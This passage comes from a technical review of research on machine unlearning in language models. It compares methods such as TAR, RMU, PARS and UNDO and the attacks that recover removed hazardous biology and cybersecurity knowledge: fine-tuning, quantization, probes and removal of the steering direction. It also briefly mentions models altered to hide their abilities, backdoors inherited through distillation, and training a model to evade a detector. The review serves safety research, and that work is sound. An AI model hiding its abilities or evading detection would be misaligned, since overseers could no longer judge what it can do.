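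Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced their earlier, more favorable results to a software error that had made the tests too similar to the training. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, down from thousands in the first version. They also found forget-set material in the data meant to preserve other abilities. The first released model had scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format but more than 45% in another format that Qi and colleagues tried. A retrained model did not have this weakness.

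However, the retrained model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. General-knowledge accuracy, the main measure in the original paper, had fallen only to about 55% and barely reflected these problems.

Che and colleagues also tested TAR, along with seven other methods. After the strongest attack they tried, TAR's biosecurity accuracy was 36%, while the other methods reached 57% to 71%. But TAR scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, against 7.8 for the original model, and Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason. Qi and colleagues gave the public TAR model 5.3 on a similar test, so the two groups seem to have tested TAR models of different quality. That difference and the different fine-tuning may explain why one group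 recovered so much more than the other.

Tamirisa and colleagues also built a version of TAR that protects refusals, using a preference loss instead of an entropy loss. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including this version, and each became substantially more willing to answer harmful requests under at least one form of tampering.

### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

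In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer methods and proposed an explanation for why retraining works so well. A language model's hidden states vary a lot along a few directions, which many inputs share, and only slightly along most others. They found that unlearning mainly changes the shared directions. Retraining on T reverses those changes for V as well, even though the facts in T and V are unrelated.

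In a simplified model of training, the proportion of the change along direction k that retraining undoes after n steps is approximately

1 − exp(−c σ_k² n)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, undoing the same proportion takes a hundred times as many steps. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the high-variance directions from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss. An earlier technique, CIR, removes similar directions from the gradient instead.

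The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions.

| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on T (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
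| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU's result agrees with the 2024 findings. Combining all three techniques worked far better, with a final score only about seven points above guessing. The combination hardly affected general knowledge (64.7%, against 65.1% for the original model). CIR accounts for most of the improvement, since MCU alone reduced recovery by only about four points.

This is much better than TAR's trade-off, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. The formula describes changes that are slow to reverse, and the information could still be in the weights. Xiao and colleagues separately argue that retraining could not reliably reconstruct the low-variance directions even with unlimited steps, but this argument covers only retraining attacks, not every way of reading the weights. Roger warned in 2024 that if a method made models truly resistant to fine-tuning,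 they could pass his test while still containing the hazardous information.

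## Reading hidden states after unlearning

Unlike fine-tuning tests, probes don't change the model's weights. But a probe also learns from examples, so some of what it recovers may come from those examples rather than from the model.

### A direction that the output layer ignores

As mentioned at the start, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that an output can lose all trace of an answer that the last hidden state still contains. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model chooses among four cities and computes their logits from a hidden state (a, b):

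- Canberra: 3a + b
- Sydney: a + b
- Melbourne: −a + b
- Perth: −3a + b

Because b adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax cancels it. If unlearning sets a to 0 for every question, each city gets a probability of exactly 25%. But b could still hold the answer, with 1 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney, 3 for Melbourne and 4 for Perth. The hidden state would be (0, 1) for "What is the capital of Australia?" and (0, 4) for "What is the capital of Western Australia?" A probe that read the second number would recover both answers.

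In the nearly flat model described at the start, a low temperature recovered the answers. Lowering the temperature can't do that here, because equal logits stay equal at any temperature. A maximum-entropy loss wouldn't remove the answer, because its gradient with respect to b is always zero.

The theorem extends this to directions that the output matrix W nearly ignores:

1. Choose a unit vector v and write the last hidden state as R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ. Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the part of the position along v that depends on the sensitive answer S, ζ is noise along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v.
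2. Changing the answer from s to s′ changes the logits by (μ_s′ − μ_s)Wv. If the entries of Wv all lie within ε of a common value, the softmax cancels that value, and what remains changes each logit by at most ε|μ_s′ − μ_s|.
3. If no logit changes by more than δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is at most δ²/2. Averaging over pairs of answers limits the information in the output to ε² Var(μ_S).
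4. If ζ is Gaussian with variance τ² and the noise doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer, the hidden state contains at least ½ log(1 + N/τ²) nats about S. N measures the spread of μ_S and equals its variance if μ_S is Gaussian. W doesn't appear in this bound.

Suppose the output layer in the example multiplied b by 1.01 for Canberra and by 1 for the other cities. Then ε is 0.005, and with four equally likely answers, the variance of b is 1.25. The output could contain at most 0.00003 nats of information about the answer, while b contains all log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

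The theorem's upper bound holds the prompt fixed, but its lower bound does not, so under the lower bound a hidden state that recorded only which question was asked would count as containing the answer. In an ordinary network, the prompt also completely determines the hidden state, so once the prompt is known, the output can't carry any further information about S, even before unlearning. The theorem makes more sense if S varies between possible worlds, like the founding year in Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. The same prompt can then produce different hidden states in models that learned different facts.

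A language model's output layer also may not ignore any hidden direction exactly. A classifier with ten outputs and 1,024 hidden dimensions must have many ignored directions because it has more dimensions than outputs, but Llama 2's output matrix has 32,000 rows and only 4,096 columns, so it may have none. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether unlearned language models store answers in such directions.

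### A text-generating probe at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output matrix, or probe, for each layer of several unlearned models. They started each probe as a copy of the model's own output matrix and trained it to predict the answers to 80% of the forget questions from that layer's hidden states. They then used each probe to generate answers to the other 20%, one token at a time. This method resembles the logit lens, but fits a matrix to each layer.

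| Benchmark | Model | Forget material | Unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | NPO, SimNPO, RMU |
| MUSE-News | Llama 2 7B | 100 articles to continue and 100 questions | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM |
| WMDP biosecurity | Zephyr-7B-beta | Exam questions without the answer options | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU |

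NPO combined with SAM is meant to resist relearning, and SURE is meant to withstand quantization, which stores weights at lower precision.

For almost every method on TOFU, the probes recovered more than appeared in the outputs. On MUSE, models unlearned with NPO, SURE and SAM reproduced practically none of the forgotten articles, but probes at several layers recovered a good deal of the text. On questions about the articles, probes at the final layers scored higher than the outputs for all five methods.

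On WMDP, the outputs of models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored close to zero for hazardous content, but the probes still recovered a substantial amount of it. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked considerably more than either under the generative probe. Earlier linear probes had found little in RMU models, perhaps because they only chose among four options. Unlearning can defeat such a probe just by disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at one position.

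These results don't directly test the theorem, which concerns the last hidden state. An intermediate layer can contain an answer that later layers discard, even if the output matrix preserves all the information in the last hidden state.

### Shared facts and a missing control

The correct answer to one MUSE question is 2005, the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, respectively, while probes at layer 28 produced 2005 for all three. However, the couple entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never seen the article could guess the year.

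TOFU has a more general problem, because its 400 forget questions cover only 20 authors. A random split would put about 16 questions on each author in the probe's training set and four in its test set. The answers overlap, since one about an author's books may also mention their genre or birthplace. For the Llama model, each probe has around 260 million weights, more than enough to memorise 320 answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe splitting the questions by author, whereas Deeb and Roger built their test from facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others.

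*Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests another way the training questions could help. It finds that unlearning on TOFU mostly suppresses the standard wording of an answer and leaves the key fact in place. Given the opening of the answer up to the author's name, the unlearned model supplied the right name about 90% of the time. A probe trained on similar answers could restore that wording. The fact would still come from the model, but a well-chosen prompt would also have revealed it.

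The natural control is to train the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set. Such models exist for TOFU and MUSE, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control. Even without a probe, the retrained MUSE model tested by Vasilev and colleagues could answer some of the questions about the forgotten articles. The continuation results are the hardest to explain without memory, since training on 80 articles should teach a probe little about the exact wording of 20 others. For the TOFU questions, we can't tell how much of the recovery was memory.

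### Training against the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which minimises

L_forget + α L_retain − (β/n) Σ_ℓ L_probe,ℓ

L_forget is the NPO loss, and L_probe,ℓ is the loss of a probe fitted to layer ℓ, summed over n layers. Because of the minus sign, training raises the probes' loss, so the forgotten text becomes harder to read from the hidden states. Like gradient ascent, this term has no upper limit and no target. Applying it to four layers in each model added about two hours to the training time.

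The first table gives TOFU results as percentages of answers that imply the truth. The third column gives the expected score of the most revealing of 64 sampled replies.

| Method | Forgotten authors | Forgotten authors, 64 samples | Forgotten authors, after relearning | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 35.0 |
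| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

The second table gives word overlap on MUSE-News before and after relearning.

| Method | Continuing forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles, before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
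| Gradient difference | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS resists relearning best on MUSE, but on TOFU it only ties with NPO, the method it builds on. The gains are also smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but PARS still revealed 13% of the answers. For MUSE, the introduction reports reductions after relearning, compared with SAM, of 61% for article text and 19% for questions, but the tables give 35% and 10%.

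The relearning scores are hard to interpret because the fine-tuning used part of the forget set. After fine-tuning, the models from two of the methods reproduced the articles better than the original model had, so the fine-tuning must have taught them some of the text from scratch.

PARS also makes the forgotten text look abnormal. The original TOFU model scored −1.8 on a membership inference measure where lower values mean less sign of memorisation. The other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Such an extreme score looks like another case of the Streisand effect, though Reisizadeh and colleagues count it as a success.

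Training against one kind of probe can also leave the information readable by another. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trains a small language model, Pythia-70M, so that a linear probe can't distinguish memorised passages from paraphrases at the last token. A new probe on hidden states averaged over all tokens still distinguished them with 91% to 96% accuracy in the middle layers. Extending the training to averaged states reduced that probe's accuracy to about chance, but the best nonlinear probe still reached 79% at one of those layers. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that penalising what a lens can read doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge.

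### How RMU scrambles hidden states

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes hidden states without setting a target for the output. For forget texts x_F and retain texts x_R, it minimises

‖h(x_F) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h_original(x_R)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, u is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. Training moves the hidden states of all forget texts toward the same meaningless vector, while retained texts keep their original hidden states.

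Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU lowers the model's confidence. If every hazardous prompt produces nearly the same hidden state, the later layers receive almost no information about the question, and the logits vary with the small error that remains. The researchers measured the highest logit at each generated token for 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and found it was generally lower after RMU.

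That is only indirect evidence of a flatter output, because the probabilities would stay the same if all the logits fell by the same amount. RMU therefore may not produce a nearly uniform distribution. For Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 28.8%, while accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

The method also works poorly in later layers if c stays the same. Hidden states there are already longer than c, and in the experiments they hardly changed during training. Dang and colleagues fixed this by scaling the random vector to the length of each hidden state.

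Much of RMU's effect is shallow. Researchers estimated the direction it adds by averaging the difference between the hidden states of the RMU model and the original on hazardous prompts. Removing that direction from the RMU version of Zephyr-7B made its replies coherent again and restored about 71% of the lost biosecurity accuracy and 45% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy. Because the recovery was only partial, RMU may also have some deeper effect.

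Quantization can undo RMU too. The post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports the average probability that models gave to forgotten answers before and after 4-bit quantization. It rose from 0.067 to 0.649 for RMU, from 0.028 to 0.672 for gradient difference, and from 0.088 to 0.210 for SimNPO. A model that had never learned the answers gave them an average probability of 0.104, which provides a control that the generative probes lack. Quantization adds no training data, so the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned weights.

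### Readouts that find less

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) found much less knowledge left after RMU and NPO. The method adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. It gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads the hidden state at the last token of each option. The average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong options, taken over questions the model can answer, gives a recognition direction. On a new question, the option furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises.

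The baseline is how often the readout picks the right option on questions the model doesn't know. It is usually about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When models hid answers because of a prompt, the readout found the right option in 70% to 87% of cases. For two models that other researchers had altered to hide their abilities, it was right in 90% and 93% of cases. The table shows the results for unlearning.

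| Model | Before | After RMU | After NPO | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.39 | – | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta, biology | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.51 | – |

In Gemma and Qwen, recognition fell to about the level of unknown questions. The drop was smaller in Zephyr, where the generative probes also found leaks after RMU and NPO. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, recognition fell to 0.34 in cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Some of the loss may therefore be general damage to the model.

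The readout uses a single direction, and RMU deliberately displaces hidden states, so the readout could miss an answer that a different probe would find. The knowledge may also have remained in the weights, which would reconcile these results with the strong recovery after fine-tuning RMU models. Dingeto allows for this by counting an answer as erased if prompts, passwords and triggers can't bring it back, even if fine-tuning could. The readout also can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had, and it can be defeated by training a model to evade it.

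In a 2026 comparison of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the direction that unlearning had added to the hidden states had mixed effects on scores for biosecurity questions. The original model scored 73.2%. The RMU version rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, and the ordinary NPO version rose from 26.6% to 56.4%, although its written replies remained incoherent. The version trained to refuse with IDK+AP rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%, and the versions trained with gradient difference and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery.

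Fine-tuning on math problems raised the RMU model's score to 69.5%, close to the original model's, but raised the IDK+AP model's score to only 40.4%. The gradient difference model's score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general-knowledge score also more than doubled, which suggests that fine-tuning had repaired a damaged model.

A correct answer may not show that the knowledge returned. Among the answers that changed after removing the RMU direction, only 40% to 47% came with an explanation that supported the chosen option. Some of the contradictions seem to be a general fault of the unlearned models, since explanations were also often contradictory for answers that were correct both before and after the removal.

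### A small network with known features

Nobody knows exactly where a language model stores a fact. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) therefore studies a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, into four and then reconstructs them. Two of the features, A and B, point in opposite directions in the hidden layer, so removing B's direction would also remove A.

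The loss used to suppress B was the usual reconstruction loss plus the square of B's output. For a true value t, the part of the loss that concerns B's output y is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is lowest at y = t/17. Dividing a good reconstruction of B by 17 would therefore minimize this part of the loss without changing how well the output ranks inputs by B. Training did almost this in one version of the network. The typical size of B's output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC for detecting B only changed from 0.853 to 0.851. This resembles the classifier whose output is almost uniform but whose top choice is usually right.

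In the main version, the output became zero for nearly every input, and the AUROC fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised the AUROC to 0.815. The hidden layer stayed fixed during suppression in this experiment, so the information was bound to survive there, and the useful finding is that such a small change could recover it.

Another attempted repair took the absolute value of B's suppressed score. This made the output larger but lowered the AUROC to 0.159, and it produced false positives for B when only A was present. A larger output is therefore not evidence of recovery unless one also tests inputs that lack the feature.

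When training could also change the hidden layer, restoring the bias no longer worked, and a linear probe scored 0.511. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the hidden states reduced the 0.722 to chance. The remaining signal for B was faint, but a researcher using only the linear probe would have concluded that it was gone.

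Most of this weakening didn't require any loss on B. When Samanta and colleagues took networks that had already suppressed B's output and trained only the other 15 outputs, the strength of B's signal in the hidden layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. The signal weakened because it interfered with reconstructing the other features and no longer served any purpose. Training on a retain set might similarly weaken forgotten facts in a language model. But B was statistically independent of the other features, whereas real facts are often related, and the paper makes no claim about language models.

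### What a probe score can show

Some of what a probe detects has nothing to do with memorisation. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trains a probe to distinguish memorised passages, such as software licences, from unmemorised paraphrases, then tests it on a passage left out of the probe's training. The paper subtracts the accuracy of a similar probe that compares two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The average difference across layers was 0.323 for Pythia-70M and 0.188 for the same network with random weights. The untrained network thus produced about three fifths of the effect, although only the trained network showed a strong effect in its deeper layers.

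Small samples add to the problem. After unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or refusal training, the probe at the last layer of Pythia-70M got 12 or 13 out of 14 correct (0.857 or 0.929), compared with 13 before. When the labels were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the best accuracy across five layers was also 0.929, so a researcher who picked the best layer could get that score by chance.

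A score below chance can also be misleading. After the model was trained against the probe, a newly fitted probe got every passage wrong at the last layer. This 0% accuracy does not show complete erasure, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct.

Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on what the model writes. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, the difference there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.116 nats per token. By contrast, Dingeto found that adding the recognition direction to a wrong option made Gemma choose it 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the recognition readout does seem to use something the model relies on.

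Comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the material avoids several of these problems. In another experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trains a small network that had memorised nine secrets to imitate a reference network that had never memorised them. The probability it gave to the secrets fell to 0.00003, and it predicted other text almost as well as before. But the probe scored 0.922 on this network and at most 0.661 on the reference network. Training it to match the reference network's output distribution therefore did not reproduce that network's hidden states.

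Such a model is rarely available for real pretraining data. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, instead compare hidden states before and after unlearning. They treat information present in both models as residual knowledge, and found that more of it was associated with greater vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct the data. But a model that was never trained on the data might contain some of the same information. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses invented entities, which should be unknown to any model, as a baseline. This is easy to do, but TOFU's invented authors have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

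### The missing test of maximum entropy

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained models with a maximum-entropy loss, on language and arithmetic, and then distilled them into new networks. Reisizadeh and colleagues, Dingeto, Dang and colleagues, and *Probe-Geometry Alignment* did not test this loss, and neither did the experiments that removed RMU's direction or quantized unlearned models. Samanta and colleagues used a different objective, which penalised the size of one output.

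For language models trained toward uniform outputs, the most direct evidence about hidden states still comes from Patil and colleagues' logit-lens attacks and later retests. Those attacks can't detect an answer stored in a direction that the output matrix ignores.

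## Distilling a flattened model into a new network

If unlearning leaves an answer in a direction that the output layer ignores, the answer doesn't affect the model's output probabilities, so a new network trained only on those probabilities can't learn it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests this method on small language models, which the researchers trained from scratch so that they knew what each one had seen.

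### Matching a model that never saw Korean

The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle model of the same size on the English alone. The oracle's predictions on Korean text are therefore an ideal reference distribution.

They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output distributions on both languages. One student started as a copy of the reference model and the other started from random weights. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero, so all three models made nearly the same predictions.

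The researchers then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result for the attacker at each point. The student that had started from the reference model relearned Korean much faster than the others, while the random student was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate and in 300-million-parameter arithmetic models, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

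This comparison separates outputs from weights more sharply than a probe can, because a probe's score depends partly on the probe itself and its training examples. The two students had the same architecture, teacher and training text, and almost the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so those weights must explain why one relearned faster. The randomly initialized student is also a control that many probe studies lack, since neither it nor its teacher had learned Korean. It did process Korean text during distillation, but its targets were the poor predictions of an English-only model. The test doesn't show where the knowledge was or what form it took.

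The control is incomplete because the first student had once learned two languages and the random student only one. Some of the first student's speed might come from having learned any second language. The speech experiment with German, described earlier, dealt with this by using control models that had lost a different language.

The result also shows a limit to what a better target can achieve. Methods that use reference distributions all try to approximate the oracle's output. This student was trained to imitate the oracle's actual output for a full pass through the pretraining text, and its weights still retained enough for it to relearn Korean quickly.

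### Unlearning first, then distilling

An oracle isn't available outside an experiment, so the researchers replaced it with models trained using ordinary unlearning methods. They compared maximum entropy, gradient difference and RMU, each at eight learning rates. The table shows the cross-entropy loss on each language for some of the runs. The aim is a high Korean loss with little change in the English loss.

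| Method and learning rate | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| Maximum entropy, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| Gradient difference, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| RMU, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.46 | 7.27 |
| RMU, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.85 | 11.28 |

These models use Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a uniform output would have a loss of log 256,000 ≈ 12.45. The maximum-entropy model's loss was very close to this, unlike that of ME+GD on TOFU. Gradient difference produced a much higher loss of 35, which means the correct token typically had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so that model was confidently wrong rather than uncertain.

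The original model answered 87.5% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 86.8% of multiplication and division problems, the operations it was meant to forget. After maximum-entropy training, these accuracies were 80% and 1.3%, compared with 62% and 6.8% after RMU. As in the earlier WMDP tests, entropy training changed the model's top answers as well as flattening its output. Gradient difference reached 81.5% and 1.5% at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, but it was very sensitive to this setting. Lowering the rate to 7 × 10⁻⁶ left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83%.

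The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same design. They used the original pretraining text, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, and as many update steps as pretraining had taken.

All three kinds of unlearned model quickly relearned what they had lost, but students distilled from them relearned it considerably more slowly in both the language and arithmetic tests. Some students relearned almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where distillation helped but the student still relearned faster than the filtered model. The researchers attribute this to the teacher, which could still solve some of the forgotten problems and had lost much of its other ability. This explanation is plausible but rests on one case.

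Label smoothing makes an image classifier a poor teacher by removing information from its outputs, but a similar loss is useful here. The maximum-entropy teacher gives nearly the same distribution at every position in Korean text, so the student can learn almost nothing from it except to be uncertain about Korean. Gradient difference also produced good teachers, although their outputs were completely different from those of the maximum-entropy teacher. A uniform target therefore doesn't seem essential, as long as the teacher hides the forgotten material thoroughly without losing much else.

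### Trading computation for robustness

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training a model from scratch. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The first setting, α, runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much of the old weights to discard. The second, β, scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student is an ordinary random network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212.

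After adding the noise, the researchers distil the unlearned model into the damaged copy. They stop when the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on retained tasks, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They measure robustness as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. A value of 0 means no improvement over unlearning alone, and 1 means that UNDO does as well as training on filtered data.

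More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness increased roughly linearly with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to make a meaningful difference. Repairing the damage at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. β mattered much less, and values below 1 usually worked at least as well as full-strength noise.

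Even β = 0, which shrinks the weights without adding noise, can be effective. Shrinking every weight by the same factor destroys no information, because dividing by 1 − α recovers the unlearned model. The erasure must therefore happen during distillation. In the Korean experiment, a student that started from intact weights could match its teacher with changes that left the old knowledge in place. A badly damaged student has to rebuild much more of the network, and presumably overwrites more of what was there.

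At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. The researchers report that it used 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. However, they measured computation in training steps, which leaves out the work of running the teacher at every distillation step. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds roughly a third to each step. That brings the total to between 80% and 107% of the computation needed for retraining, in addition to the original training run. The saving is more convincing for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones, since they would only have to add the unlearning step.

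The researchers also compared UNDO, at α = 0.6, with methods designed to resist relearning, including SAM and RepNoise, which adds noise to the hidden states for forgotten material. Several methods, including plain maximum entropy, did well before any fine-tuning. After 40 steps of fine-tuning, many of them had lost much of their advantage, and after 500 steps UNDO still had the best trade-off between performance on retained and forgotten material.

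### Weaker results on a real model

The test on hazardous knowledge used Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with two billion parameters, and the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The standard forget and retain texts differ in so many ways that a model can learn to tell them apart without learning which subject to forget, much as outlier exposure can teach a classifier to recognise the source of an image. The researchers therefore first had a language model rewrite the texts as questions and answers in a common format.

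UNDO made maximum entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning in biosecurity and cybersecurity. But it lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 4.88% on average, and its overall trade-off was similar to that of other methods.

The main reason seems to be a lack of distillation data. Gemma-2-2B originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the researchers could distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many, so they had to keep the damage mild. With α = 0.25, the repaired model scored 0.49 on MMLU, compared with 0.55 for the original. With α = 0.35 it scored 0.37, and with α = 0.6 it scored 0.25, which is no better than guessing. The researchers expect companies with more computation and the original data to do better. That may be right, but nobody has shown it, and all the strong results come from models with 300 million parameters or fewer.

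In the post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, the paper's first author is more pessimistic, arguing that a network doesn't store abilities in separate parts, so removing one means rebuilding much of the structure that the others depend on. On this view, unlearning that resists a determined attacker may be impossible without a lot of compute, and enough damage to the weights is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it.

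Oracle matching is good evidence that training on outputs isn't enough. It doesn't rule out methods that use less compute and act on hidden states or gradients, such as the combination Xiao and colleagues used to make retraining much less effective. Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays also suggest that the compute needed depends on how the model learned the material.

### What a student can still learn from its teacher

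Distillation leaves behind only what the teacher's outputs don't reveal, and those outputs can reveal information about examples the student never sees. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers to memorise data with random labels, so that no label could be predicted from other examples. They then trained students on the teacher's output probabilities for some of the data and tested them on the rest. In a small example with three classes, a student trained only on the labels for 60% of the data was right about 30% of the time on the remaining examples, as expected from guessing. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead was right about 50% of the time.

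The leak was larger when small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 113. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training some teachers after they had memorised their training sums but before they learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, and with enough examples, students correctly answered every held-out sum that the teacher had memorised, but did no better than the teacher on other sums. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher's outputs were so close to ordinary labels that the students' results no longer depended on the teacher.

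The teacher therefore still needs unlearning even if the forgotten material is removed from the distillation text. If a teacher has learned who all of Harry Potter's friends are, a sentence that mentions only one of them can still lead it to assign probability to the others. Unlearning should suppress those probabilities too, but it may fail for some wordings of a question, as the entropy edits of Patil and colleagues did. A student distilled from such a teacher on a large and varied body of text could learn the answer from those wordings.

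In a related effect called subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a teacher that favors owls can pass on the preference through number sequences. Early experiments suggested that this happens only if teacher and student start from the same weights, and the first author's post uses this to explain why a fresh student is safe. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect is weaker with different starting weights but does not disappear. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favorite animal and counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control model did.

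| Teacher and student (about 160 million parameters, except the last row) | Runs above every control (%) | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

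These results don't transfer directly to unlearning, because the teachers expressed their preference when prompted, whereas an unlearned teacher's outputs are supposed to conceal its knowledge. The students were also pretrained models rather than random networks. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students acquired abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off) as well as preferences. Fresh weights therefore reduce what a student inherits, but the student still needs a relearning test.

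### Filtering the pretraining data instead

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can leave the unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than those in the distillation experiments. A list of keywords flagged documents that might contain hazardous biology, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text and had no visible loss of other abilities. They could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

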